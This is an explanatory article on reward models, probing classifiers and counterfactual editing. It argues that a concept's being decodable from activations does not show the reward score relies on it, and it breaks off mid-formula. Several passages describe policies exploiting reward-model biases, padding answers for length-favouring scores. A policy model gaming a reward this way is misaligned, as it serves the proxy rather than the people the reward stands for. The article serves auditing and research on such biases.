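# Does a reward model use a concept that can be decoded from it?

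## Reward models, probes and what it means to use a concept

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, meant to track how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human judgements and can then use its scores in place of those judgements, either to pick the best of several responses or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a language model (the policy) to produce higher-scoring responses. Training a policy this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

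Because the reward model's score shapes the policy, people want to know what determines the score, and one common way to find out is to look inside the network. While processing a response, the network computes long vectors of numbers called activations. A simple classifier trained on those vectors, called a probe, can often tell whether the response was long, polite, hedged or correct. But a probe can detect a property even if the reward model does not reward or punish it.

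A probe can detect length accurately in a reward model that doesn't favour long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had a language model pad correct answers from about 171 words to about 477, then trained a probe on each reward model's activations to tell the padded answers from the originals. In four of the five models, the probe reached an AUC between 0.996 and 1.000. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random long answer above a random short one; guessing gives 0.5.) Yet several of these four models penalised length, choosing the correct answer over a wrong one less often when the correct answer was wordy. The fifth, an older model built on a network called DeBERTa, clearly favoured long answers, although its probe had the lowest AUC, 0.837.

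### From pairs of responses to a score

The training data for a reward model are comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking splits into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 of them, each with a winner and a loser. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability that a labeller prefers the winner:

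P(winner preferred) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the network scores the winner 2.0 and the loser 0.5. It then gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(2.0 − 0.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The loss falls as the score difference grows, at a rate equal to one minus the predicted probability. That rate is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so training responds most to the pairs that the network ranks wrongly.

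Two features of this loss matter later. Only the difference between scores enters it, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. And because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, one could add a different constant for every prompt and the loss would still not move. Training therefore leaves the scores of responses to different prompts without a fixed common scale. (The InstructGPT developers set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.)

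The loss contains no term for length, politeness or correctness. Making the reward depend on length would lower the loss if labellers liked long answers for their own sake, or if they cared only about quality and the better answers in the data happened to be longer.

The network itself is usually a language model with its last step replaced. A transformer, the standard design, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every position: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. A language model would finish by turning the last vector into probabilities for the next token. In a reward model, a linear reward head takes that step's place:

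r = w·h + b.

Here h is the activation at the last token after the last layer, w is a learned vector of the same length, and b is a constant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the default design, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the same design, in which training and scoring both use only the output at the last token. A reward model in the narrow sense gives one score to the whole response, while related networks score each token or each reasoning step.

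In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the insides of reward models, Nadaf (2026) works with a Skywork model that has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each layer only adds to the activation, so the final activation is a sum of 65 vectors, one from the original token and two from each layer. The head computes the score from that sum along a single direction, w, so the activation can hold plenty of information that doesn't affect the score.

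### Reading a concept, and relying on it

A concept here is any property z of the input that people can name and label. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard way to look for one. Researchers record a trained network's activations at some layer for many labelled inputs, then train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict z from those activations while the network stays fixed. The probe is usually linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold.

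A probe's accuracy depends on the probe and the probing data as well as the network, so it is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones. A small gap suggests that the probe succeeds because of its own capacity. A concept counts as decodable when a probe predicts it from the activations more accurately than such baselines do.

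A reward model uses a concept at a given layer if changing the concept's representation there, with the rest held fixed, changes the score. This differs from decodability, which relates the activation to the response it was computed from rather than to its effect on the score. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this difference as a general problem for probing, because the method relies on activity that correlates with upstream states of the world, and an intervention is needed to show that the activity has a role downstream.

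A claim about correlation is often confused with the claims that a concept can be decoded from a reward model and that the model uses it. "The score goes up with length" can mean that longer responses tend to have higher scores, or that making a response longer raises its score. Both differ from "length can be read from the activations", and evidence from one model can support some of these claims but not others. Fein and colleagues tested a newer Skywork model, then top of the RewardBench2 leaderboard for reward models. Their length probe had an AUC of 0.999 on it, and the model's scores had a positive rank correlation of 0.27 with length across the responses in RewardBench2. Yet they class it among the models that overcorrect, preferring concise wrong answers to wordy right ones on the mathematics problems.

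A reward model's score can correlate with length even if padding an answer with filler doesn't raise it. This would happen if the score depended only on quality and better answers tended to be longer. The free constant for each prompt can also produce a correlation, since prompts that call for long answers may have higher scores overall. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length for five models on candidate answers to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Its absolute size averaged 0.32 when they pooled all the prompts and 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. Researchers who report a correlation should say whether they pooled prompts or compared answers to the same prompt.

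### Carrying information without using it

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they began training classifiers on brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They argue that the dictum is false even if "represents" means only that the pattern carries the information and plays a role in the system because of it.

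The best argument for the dictum relies on linear classifiers. A downstream neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a weighted sum recovers the property, the brain could recover it too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier is greedy, meaning that it exploits any combination of inputs that separates the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses that combination.

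Their example is visual motion. Most cells in the area called MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1, the primary visual cortex, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in one brain-scanning study they cite, classifiers identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and 65 per cent from MT+. Decoding can also miss information that an area represents. In macaques, researchers could not decode whose face the animal saw from scans of certain face-processing areas, although single-neuron recordings show that those areas represent identity strongly.

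Only some of these problems apply to reward models. A brain scan averages over a block of tissue more than two millimetres across, but a researcher can record every number in an activation exactly, so failures caused by blurred measurement don't arise. A classifier trained on activations will still use any information that helps it predict the label. However, the researcher knows exactly how the reward model's last step uses the activation, and can change the activation and run the rest of the network again, which is rarely possible in a brain.

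Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the distinction into a test for language networks. A successful probe shows that a pattern of activations carries information about a property. To show that the network uses this information, one must edit the activations so that the information is reduced for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the downstream part of the network. The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the network then does worse at its task, it was using the information.

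The second condition guards against false positives. If an edit meant to remove information about length also damages information about correctness, a drop in the score doesn't show that the reward model uses length. Harding accepts that no one can check every other property, and that when two properties are strongly correlated, there may be no fact about which one the activation represents. This may be true of thoroughness and length.

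Defining use by whether a model gets worse when a concept is removed is too narrow for auditing a reward model. When Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from the DeBERTa-based model and had it choose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, its accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent, so its reliance on length had been making it less accurate. The broader definition, which counts any change in the score, covers both helpful reliance and the harmful reliance that an auditor is usually looking for.

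Harding also requires that a representation be capable of being wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this criterion on the grounds that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success within a particular domain. The dispute is philosophical, but it points to a practical problem for probing. A reward model's score might depend on the network's own estimate of whether an answer is correct, and that estimate might often be wrong. A probe trained on the true labels would then perform badly, even though the network uses its estimate on every input.

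### Four combinations

A concept can be decodable from a reward model, used by it, or both. In the table below, the hedging entry matches what Fein and colleagues observed in their models, and the other three are invented.

| | Changing the concept changes the score | Changing the concept leaves the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A linear probe reads it** | Hedging. The probe detects "I'm not entirely sure", and adding the phrase lowers the score. | British or American spelling. The probe tells them apart, and swapping one for the other has no effect. |
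| **A linear probe misses it** | Matching tone. The score is higher when a formal question gets a formal answer, or a casual one a casual answer. | The weekday on which someone wrote the answer. The probe does no better than its baselines, and no edit to the date matters. |

People often forget the lower left cell, where the reward model uses a concept that a linear probe can't decode. Suppose that at some middle layer one entry of the activation is +1 for a formal question and −1 for a casual one, and a second entry does the same for the answer. The tones match at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and clash at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). If the four cases are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0) for both matching and clashing pairs, and every linear probe on these two entries has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A later feed-forward step can still multiply the two entries and feed the product to the score.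 A probe with its own hidden layer would find the match, but Barez and colleagues point out the opposite problem with flexible probes, which is that the probe may be computing the concept itself.

Whether a concept can be decoded therefore depends on the layer, and so does whether the model uses it. Harding requires probes to resemble the downstream part of the network. At the final activation only a linear head remains, so linear probes meet this requirement exactly. By then the match of tones must have become something that changes r, and because r is a linear function of h, a linear probe will usually find at least a trace of it. At layer 10 of 32, linear probes are a much looser match, because 22 layers of non-linear computation remain and attention can still carry information from earlier tokens to the last one. In the Skywork model that Nadaf studied, the difference between a preferred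 and a rejected response, measured along w, reached half its final size only about nine-tenths of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, another model with 32 layers, it reached half its final size between 64 and 78 per cent of the way through, depending on the type of comparison.

A network can also retain information about a concept after it has finished using it. If layer 10 uses length to compute something else, the length information may persist to the last layer without being used again. Erasing it there would not change the score, which could be misread as evidence that length never mattered.

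The inputs matter just as much, because Harding defines use one input at a time. A reward model could easily depend on length only when the prompt asks for a short answer. Fein and colleagues found the penalty on wordiness in correct answers to mathematics problems, and they built new length probes for open-ended instructions. No single test can support the general claim that "the model uses length", so a defensible claim specifies the inputs and the layer, as in "the score depends on length in correct mathematics answers, through the final activation".

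### What hangs on the difference

Optimisation against a reward model acts on the features that affect its score. If the score is quality plus 0.01 for every word, a candidate with quality 1.0 and 200 words scores 3.0, while a worse one with quality 0.2 and 450 words scores 4.7. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates will therefore favour padding, and reinforcement learning will push the policy towards it. If the bonus per word is zero, the better answer scores higher, although a length probe could work equally well on both versions of the model.

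InstructGPT's training included a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started from, to limit over-optimisation of this kind. The penalty restrains the policy, but the reward model still scores padded answers higher. Longer outputs after training do not prove that a reward model rewards length, because better answers tend to be longer and a policy may grow wordier even under a score that ignores length.

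Repairs can also fail this way. Erasing a concept that the score does not use leaves every score unchanged, so the policy faces the same incentives as before. A clumsy erasure can make the reward model worse by removing information that the score should use. Fein and colleagues saw this with stated confidence. They appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether each reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its ability to get the question right. In the newer Skywork model, removing the confidence directions at full strength reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

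## Why a successful probe does not show reliance

The last step of a reward model responds to the activation only through its component along w. If the final activation changes from h to h + δ, the score changes by

r(h + δ) − r(h) = w·δ,

because w·h and b cancel. When δ is a multiple of a direction v with w·v = 0, the change is exactly zero, however large the multiple. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the directions at right angles to w fill a space of 4,095 dimensions, and a probe can draw on all of them.

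A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Let w = (2, 0), b = 0 and h = (q, z), where q is the quality of a response and z is +1 for British spelling and −1 for American. A good answer has activations (1.5, +1) in British spelling and (1.5, −1) in American, and a poor one has (0.3, +1) and (0.3, −1). The scores are 3.0, 3.0, 0.6 and 0.6. A probe with weights v = (0, 1) identifies the spelling every time, yet flipping the second coordinate or setting it to zero doesn't change any of the scores. If the head's weights are changed to w = (2, 0.5), the scores become 3.5, 2.5, 1.1 and 0.1, so each answer scores one point higher in British spelling than in American. The same probe is still perfectly accurate because the activations haven't changed.

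In a real model, w·v is rarely exactly zero. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016, so a cosine of that size is not evidence of a connection. A small cosine can still matter if the activation moves far along v, so comparing w·δ with the usual reward gap between two responses is more informative than looking at the angle.

The argument also assumes that v is the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes, but a probe's weights may not point in that direction. Suppose spelling affects both coordinates, so that h = (q + z, z), and w = (2, 0). A probe with weights v = (0, 1) can still classify spelling perfectly, and w·v = 0. But switching from American to British spelling moves the activation by (2, 2), which raises the score by 4. A reward model can therefore rely on a concept even when the probe's weights are at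 right angles to w.

Because the head is linear, the dot product of w with a difference of means equals the average score of the examples with the concept minus the average score of those without it. Alignment between w and a difference of means is therefore just another measure of the correlation between score and concept. It is evidence about reliance only if the two groups of examples match in everything else.

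At earlier layers w no longer settles the question, because later layers can turn a direction orthogonal to w into one that is not. The relevant vector there is the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each entry of the activation changes, and which differs from input to input. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, built a measure of this kind for language models, using the loss on the next token rather than a reward. For a single direction v of length 1, it starts from the share of the squared gradient that lies along v,

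Σ(v·g)² / Σ|g|²,

and compares this with 1/d, the share expected for a random direction in d dimensions. At a reward model's final activation g equals w for every input, and the share reduces to the squared cosine between v and w.

One study followed 12 linguistic properties through 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia language models. The probes usually kept improving throughout training, but the loss's sensitivity to several properties, including part of speech, peaked early and then declined, though it stayed above the level for control probes. So a property can remain just as decodable while the output becomes less sensitive to it. Gradients describe only the effects of small changes, so low sensitivity by this measure doesn't rule out an effect from a large change.

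### Concepts inherited from the language model

The geometry shows that a reward model's activations could contain concepts the model doesn't use. There is also good reason to expect that they do, because a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, and predicting the next word of ordinary text requires information about topic, tone, dialect and much else.

Preference training does little to make the network discard any of this information. Let p be the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice. The gradient of the pair's loss is −(1 − p)w at the winner's final activation and (1 − p)w at the loser's, so the loss pushes these activations only along w. Updates to the earlier layers can disturb other information as a side effect, but removing the spelling from the example above would not lower the loss.

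In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a property stays decodable when it is useless for the task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. Others saw the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy from one of the networks trained only on past-tense pairs, and with 82.9 per cent accuracy from its counterpart trained on ordinary pairs.

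Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a separate comparison on the full training data, replacing those vectors with random ones cut the tense probe's accuracy for the same network design from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Pretraining was not the whole explanation. In an artificial task on strings of letters, the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The letter had no bearing on the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. The networks tested were far smaller and older in design than a current reward model, which has had more pretraining and has more room for information it doesn't need.

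### What MRMBench measures

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that researchers have used to probe many reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each attribute, they train a linear probe on the final activation using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and test it on about 1,000 more. In the easy version, each attribute has two classes, such as harmful and harmless.

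The probe averages 75.2 per cent accuracy on the easy version with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model used as a baseline, and 79.6 per cent with GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The main text describes the baselines as trained on preference data, but the full results in the longer version of *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) label them as not trained on it, and they have the names of publicly released language models. If the full results are right, nearly all of the probe's accuracy was available before anyone trained a reward model.

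The averages are less impressive than they look because the classes are unequal. In the training data for complexity, 12,016 responses are basic and 1,859 are expert, so a classifier that always answers "basic" would be right 87 per cent of the time. The test sets have their own proportions, but the results of a third model, RM-Gemma-2B, probably show the accuracy of always giving the same answer on them.

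| Accuracy on the easy version (%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 79.6 | 74.4 |

A reward model built on OpenLLaMA scores exactly the same as RM-Gemma-2B on four of the six attributes and within 0.2 points of it on the other two. RM-Gemma-2B also scores 71.7 on helpfulness in the hard version, which has three classes but the same group of "helpful" responses. Always guessing the same class would produce both results.

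If that inference is right, probes on the 8B reward model clearly beat constant guessing only on harmlessness. On the other five attributes, their accuracy is within three points of constant guessing, and the chat model's is below it. The average therefore can't support a claim that all six attributes are decodable. The activations may still encode the other five, since plain accuracy is a poor measure when one class dominates, and AUC might show a signal that accuracy hides. Harmlessness remains a good example of inheritance, with accuracy of 80.4 per cent for the chat model and 90.9 per cent for the reward model. The rise suggests that reward training made harmlessness easier to decode, but it doesn't show how much the reward model's score depends on harmlessness.

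### Distance is not reliance

Wang, Huo and colleagues also propose inference-time probing, a way to identify which attributes a reward model relies on for a particular response. For each attribute, they group labelled examples into clusters by label and compute the centre c of each cluster's final activations. For a new response with final activations h, they measure the distance |h − c| to each centre. They interpret a smaller distance to the harmlessness centres as greater reliance on harmlessness. For example, a request for pipe bomb instructions is close to those centres.

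They support the method in two ways. First, they trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons and used each to fine-tune a language model. For every attribute, the correlation between probe accuracy on the hard version of the benchmark and the tuned model's win rate exceeded 0.8. Second, they used distance as a measure of confidence during reinforcement learning, discarding any response more than 140 units from every centre. The resulting model won 62.5 per cent of its comparisons with the starting model, against 57.3 per cent for ordinary training and 54.3 per cent when they discarded the same number of responses at random.

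These results are useful for choosing a reward model and for filtering its scores, but they don't establish reliance, because the distance doesn't involve w. In the earlier example, where h = (q, z), if the centres for British and American spelling are (1, 1) and (1, −1), a response at (1.1, 1) is 0.1 from the British centre. That distance is the same for a reward head w = (2, 0), under which spelling has no effect, and for w = (0, 2), under which spelling determines the whole score, so it can't show whether the reward model uses spelling.

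The correlation across ten reward models also has a simpler explanation. The models differ in their starting network and in how much preference data they were trained on, and more data could improve both the probe's accuracy and the tuned policy without one causing the other.

The filtering experiment intervenes on the policy's training data rather than on the reward model. It shows that rewards are less trustworthy for responses far from the labelled examples, possibly because those responses are unfamiliar to the reward model. Huo and colleagues report an ablation that supports this explanation. The filter kept nearly all its benefit with a single centre for each attribute, which cannot separate verbose from succinct or harmful from harmless. The win rate was 63.0 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent with two centres and 57.4 per cent with no filter.

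### Baselines for a probe

The simplest baseline is to guess the same label every time, and MRMBench shows why every accuracy figure should appear next to that baseline's accuracy. Testing on held-out responses is just as necessary, because a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can perfectly fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 training examples, including a random one.

Comparing a probe with a classifier trained on the raw text shows how much the network contributes. Some concepts are so plain in the text that nearly any encoding would preserve them. In the length experiment by Fein and colleagues, a word count would probably separate the padded answers from the originals almost as well as the probes did. A probe that only matches the text classifier may be detecting the same surface cues, but if it does better when both are trained on the same labelled examples, that suggests the network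 has made the concept easier to extract.

Probing the language model from which the reward model started shows how much changed during reward training. If the probe is equally accurate on both models, the reward model probably inherited the concept. If accuracy is higher on the reward model, training affected how the network encodes the concept, perhaps because the score depends on it or because the preference data contain more text of the relevant kind. *Probing Classifiers* also recommends probing a version of the network with random weights. Studies cited there found that probes can extract significant information from such networks, even though they have learned nothing.

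Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early pretrained language model, for parts of speech. For the control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

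A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely affected that accuracy and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

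This design doesn't carry over directly to reward models, where most concepts are properties of a whole response. If each response received its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new responses, and every real probe would pass. The random labels must be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them to positions in a text. Its probes predict success from a model's hidden state, and they could do well by detecting the position and guessing its usual success rate. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. For a LLaMA model, the real probes' AUC was on average 0.284 higher than the second control's.

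Some prompts tend to get hedged answers, so a probe trained to detect hedging in a reward model might detect the kind of prompt instead. To measure how well the probe could do from the prompt alone, researchers can shuffle the hedging labels among responses to the same prompt and retrain the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the original control task is unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when random weights replaced the trained ones. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the network's activations reveal word identity, as well as on the power of the probe. This makes selectivity most useful for comparing probes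 or layers under the same control.

The probe's capacity matters less for a difference of means, which doesn't require fitting a classifier. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) takes such directions from one set of examples and applies them unchanged to another. It compares them with directions computed from shuffled labels and with random directions, and scales each comparison by the spread of the control results. The spread matters because a single random direction can do well by luck. A probe that passes all these comparisons has found the concept in the activations, but the comparisons measure only the probe's accuracy and don't involve the reward.

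### Moving the probe without moving the output

Researchers can also change the activations and see whether the probe's reading and the model's output change together. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, using two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They first replaced the models' feed-forward steps with a network of sparse features, only a few of which are active on any input. They could then trace a chosen number back to the features that contributed to it, producing a graph whose nodes are features.

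The researchers traced two graphs for each prompt. One ended at the score of a linear probe for a concept such as toxicity, and the other at the model's preference for its next token. The graphs shared some nodes, but each also had many of its own. The researchers then ablated a group of nodes, removing those features' contributions, and reran the model.

In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the nodes that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph cut the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 but did not change the most likely next token for any prompt. Ablating the nodes that appeared only in the next-token graph changed that token for every prompt and left the average probe score at 101.8. Much of the computation that produced the toxicity reading therefore made no difference to the most likely next token.

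The separation was less clean for truthfulness. Ablating the probe's own nodes lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the token in 25 per cent of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same ablation changed neither the score nor the token, so that result provides no evidence of separate pathways.

The experiment by Palit and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that a model's internal beliefs and its output are separable computations. They chose the probe's nodes partly because those nodes were missing from the next-token graph, so we should expect a small effect on the next token. In the toxicity test, removing the shared nodes changed the token in 38 per cent of cases and lowered the probe score by 66.0 points, so part of the computation behind the probe's reading did affect the output. Even when the top token stayed the same, its probability may have changed, or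 later words may have been affected.

Neither network was a reward model, whose single continuous score would register smaller effects than a choice of token does. The study still shows that a probe's output can't replace a measurement of the reward. If someone edits a reward model until a probe no longer detects flattery, the edit has changed what the probe reads but may not have changed the reward.

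### What a probe does establish

A probe that beats its baselines shows that a simple classifier can extract a concept from a particular layer, for inputs like those tested. This result narrows the list of concepts to test, and comparing layers can suggest where in the network to intervene.

A successful probe also indicates what the reward model could come to use. If developers retrain the reward head on new comparisons in which the preferred answers happen to use British spelling, the head's direction w can turn towards spelling while the rest of the network stays the same. An auditor who finds a decodable but unused concept should therefore repeat the reliance test after any retraining. A probe might also predict which answers are correct better than the reward model's score does, if the head leaves out information about correctness.

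The probe can't show whether the concept raises or lowers the score, or by how much. Higher probe accuracy doesn't reliably make a large effect more likely, either. *Probing Classifiers* describes experiments that removed properties from a language model's activations. Removing a property that a probe could decode with high accuracy did not necessarily cause a large drop in performance.

Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, but how much it rules out depends on the layer. If no linear probe on the final activation can separate responses with the concept from responses without it, the score can't separate them either, because it is also a linear function of that activation. Even so, effects can cancel. A reward model might score longer responses higher on open-ended prompts and lower on factual ones. Across a balanced mixture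 of the two, a linear probe could still decode length perfectly while the average effect of length on the score was zero.

At earlier layers, a failed linear probe rules out much less, because later steps may extract a concept that the probe misses, such as whether the tones of the question and answer match. A sensible follow-up is a probe with a small hidden layer and its own control task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a check of this kind on small networks trained on sequence tasks. A linear probe recovered one property poorly from a transformer layer, with an accuracy of 0.560, and a probe with one hidden layer reached only 0.525, so the restriction to linear probes didn't cause the poor result. Even if both probes fail on a reward model, the concept may still be present in the activations of earlier tokens, from which a later attention step can retrieve it.

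## Editing responses to see whether the score depends on a concept

The simplest way to test whether a reward model relies on a concept is to change the concept in a response's text, leave the rest alone and compare the two scores. This requires no access to the model's activations. Suppose that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to an answer lowers its score from 2.1 to 1.4. The score then depends on something the phrase introduced. Training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt, but both versions answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

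Let y(1) be a response with the concept and y(0) the same response without it. The effect of the concept on that response to prompt x is

r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)),

and the mean over many prompts and responses is the average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of medical trials. Ordinary data contain only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other.

The average score of unedited responses that have the concept, minus the average score of those that lack it, measures only a correlation between the concept and the score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call this difference the naive estimate in *RATE*. If helpful answers tend to be longer, a reward model that scores only length will seem to reward helpfulness, however many responses the auditor collects.

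Reading the responses closely is not much more reliable. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to compare higher- and lower-scoring responses and name behaviours that might explain the difference. The researchers tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, both edits moved the score as predicted for only 35 to 38 per cent of the explanations. Clumsy edits may have caused some of the failures, but a visible difference between two responses is still weak evidence about what the score depends on.

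### Making matched pairs

For some concepts, a script can make the edit by a fixed rule, such as stripping the Markdown symbols from a response or inserting a set phrase. *What to Edit Next* (2026) reports a very small test of this general kind on a reward model that scores short suggestions for editing an image. Its developers padded ten suggestions with modifiers that left the proposed edit unchanged, and the reward model scored all ten padded versions higher. If padding were as likely to lower the score as to raise it, this would happen in about one in a thousand such tests. When the developers trained a policy on this reward without a correction, its suggestions grew from 11.9 to 17.0 characters on average.

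When a rule makes the edit, the auditor knows exactly which characters changed, but the edit may still change more than one concept. For example, adding a hedge also makes the answer longer. Position may matter too. Since the reward head reads the activation at the last token, a phrase at the end of a response may have a different effect from the same phrase at the start. Adding a neutral phrase of similar length in the same position is a useful control for both length and position. A control is also needed because scores change even when nothing relevant has changed. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models perform substantially worse when inputs are transformed in ways that preserve their meaning or ranking.

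Shortening a response by a fixed rule is harder, because the cut may remove something that matters. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on shortcuts, rejects a shortened response if it shares too few tokens with the original. The threshold is stricter for mathematics and code, and in structured domains the shortened response must keep every number. If no edit passes, the method sets the example's sensitivity to zero. That is a reasonable default for training, but an auditor should record the example as missing, because its sensitivity hasn't been measured.

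Changing a response's tone, jargon or flattery usually requires a language model to rewrite it, and the model tends to change several things at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample pair for length. The short version lists three benefits of exercise. The long version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, and replaces "stress" with cortisol levels. The long version could score higher because of its length, its extra information or its technical vocabulary. In the politeness pairs of *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the more polite response is 29 per cent longer and has 37 per cent more hedges. It also contains an exclamation mark in 41 per cent of pairs, while the other response never does.

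Even side effects that look trivial can affect the score. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often scores a response higher when it has redundant spaces between words. If a rewriter alters the spacing while changing the tone, the score could therefore change because of the spacing rather than the tone.

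Their own pairs come from three language models made by different companies, so that one model's habits are less likely to explain a result. When they checked the edits, more than 90 per cent of the rewritten responses contained the intended attribute for 16 of the 17 candidate biases. The exception was long, multi-sentence bullet points, at 77.3 per cent. To save money, they used the original response as the version without the attribute, but for one attribute, praise for staying vigilant, 33.1 per cent of the originals already had it. If adding it again does nothing, the measured average for that attribute is about two-thirds of the real effect.

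RM-Bench supplies ready-made pairs, with three versions of each response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one in Markdown. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses such pairs to study and correct reward models, a language model wrote the two plainer versions from the Markdown original. Comparing the two detailed versions nearly isolates formatting, while comparing the concise version with a detailed one also changes how much the answer contains. The benchmark also compares good and bad answers across styles, so a correct answer in a plain style can be paired with a wrong one in an elaborate style. When *RM-Bench* (2024) appeared, even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance on such pairs.

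### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to deal with the side effects of rewriting. In one of their published samples, the concept is whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should hardly matter. The review began with "Imagine" and was full of typing errors. GPT-4o replaced "Imagine" with "Picture" but also corrected the errors in the same passage, and the score from ArmoRM, the reward model, rose from 0.064 to 0.096. Taken at face value, the difference suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 0.032, but the corrections may have contributed to the increase.

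GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. This second rewrite restored "Imagine" but not the errors, and it scored 0.095. The two rewrites' scores differ by only 0.001. For every response, RATE compares the scores of the first and second rewrites and ignores the original's score.

Write Re(y, 1) for the rewriter's attempt to give y the concept and Re(y, 0) for its attempt to take the concept away. Leaving out the prompt, the estimated effect for a response that starts without the concept is

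r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)),

and for a response that starts with it,

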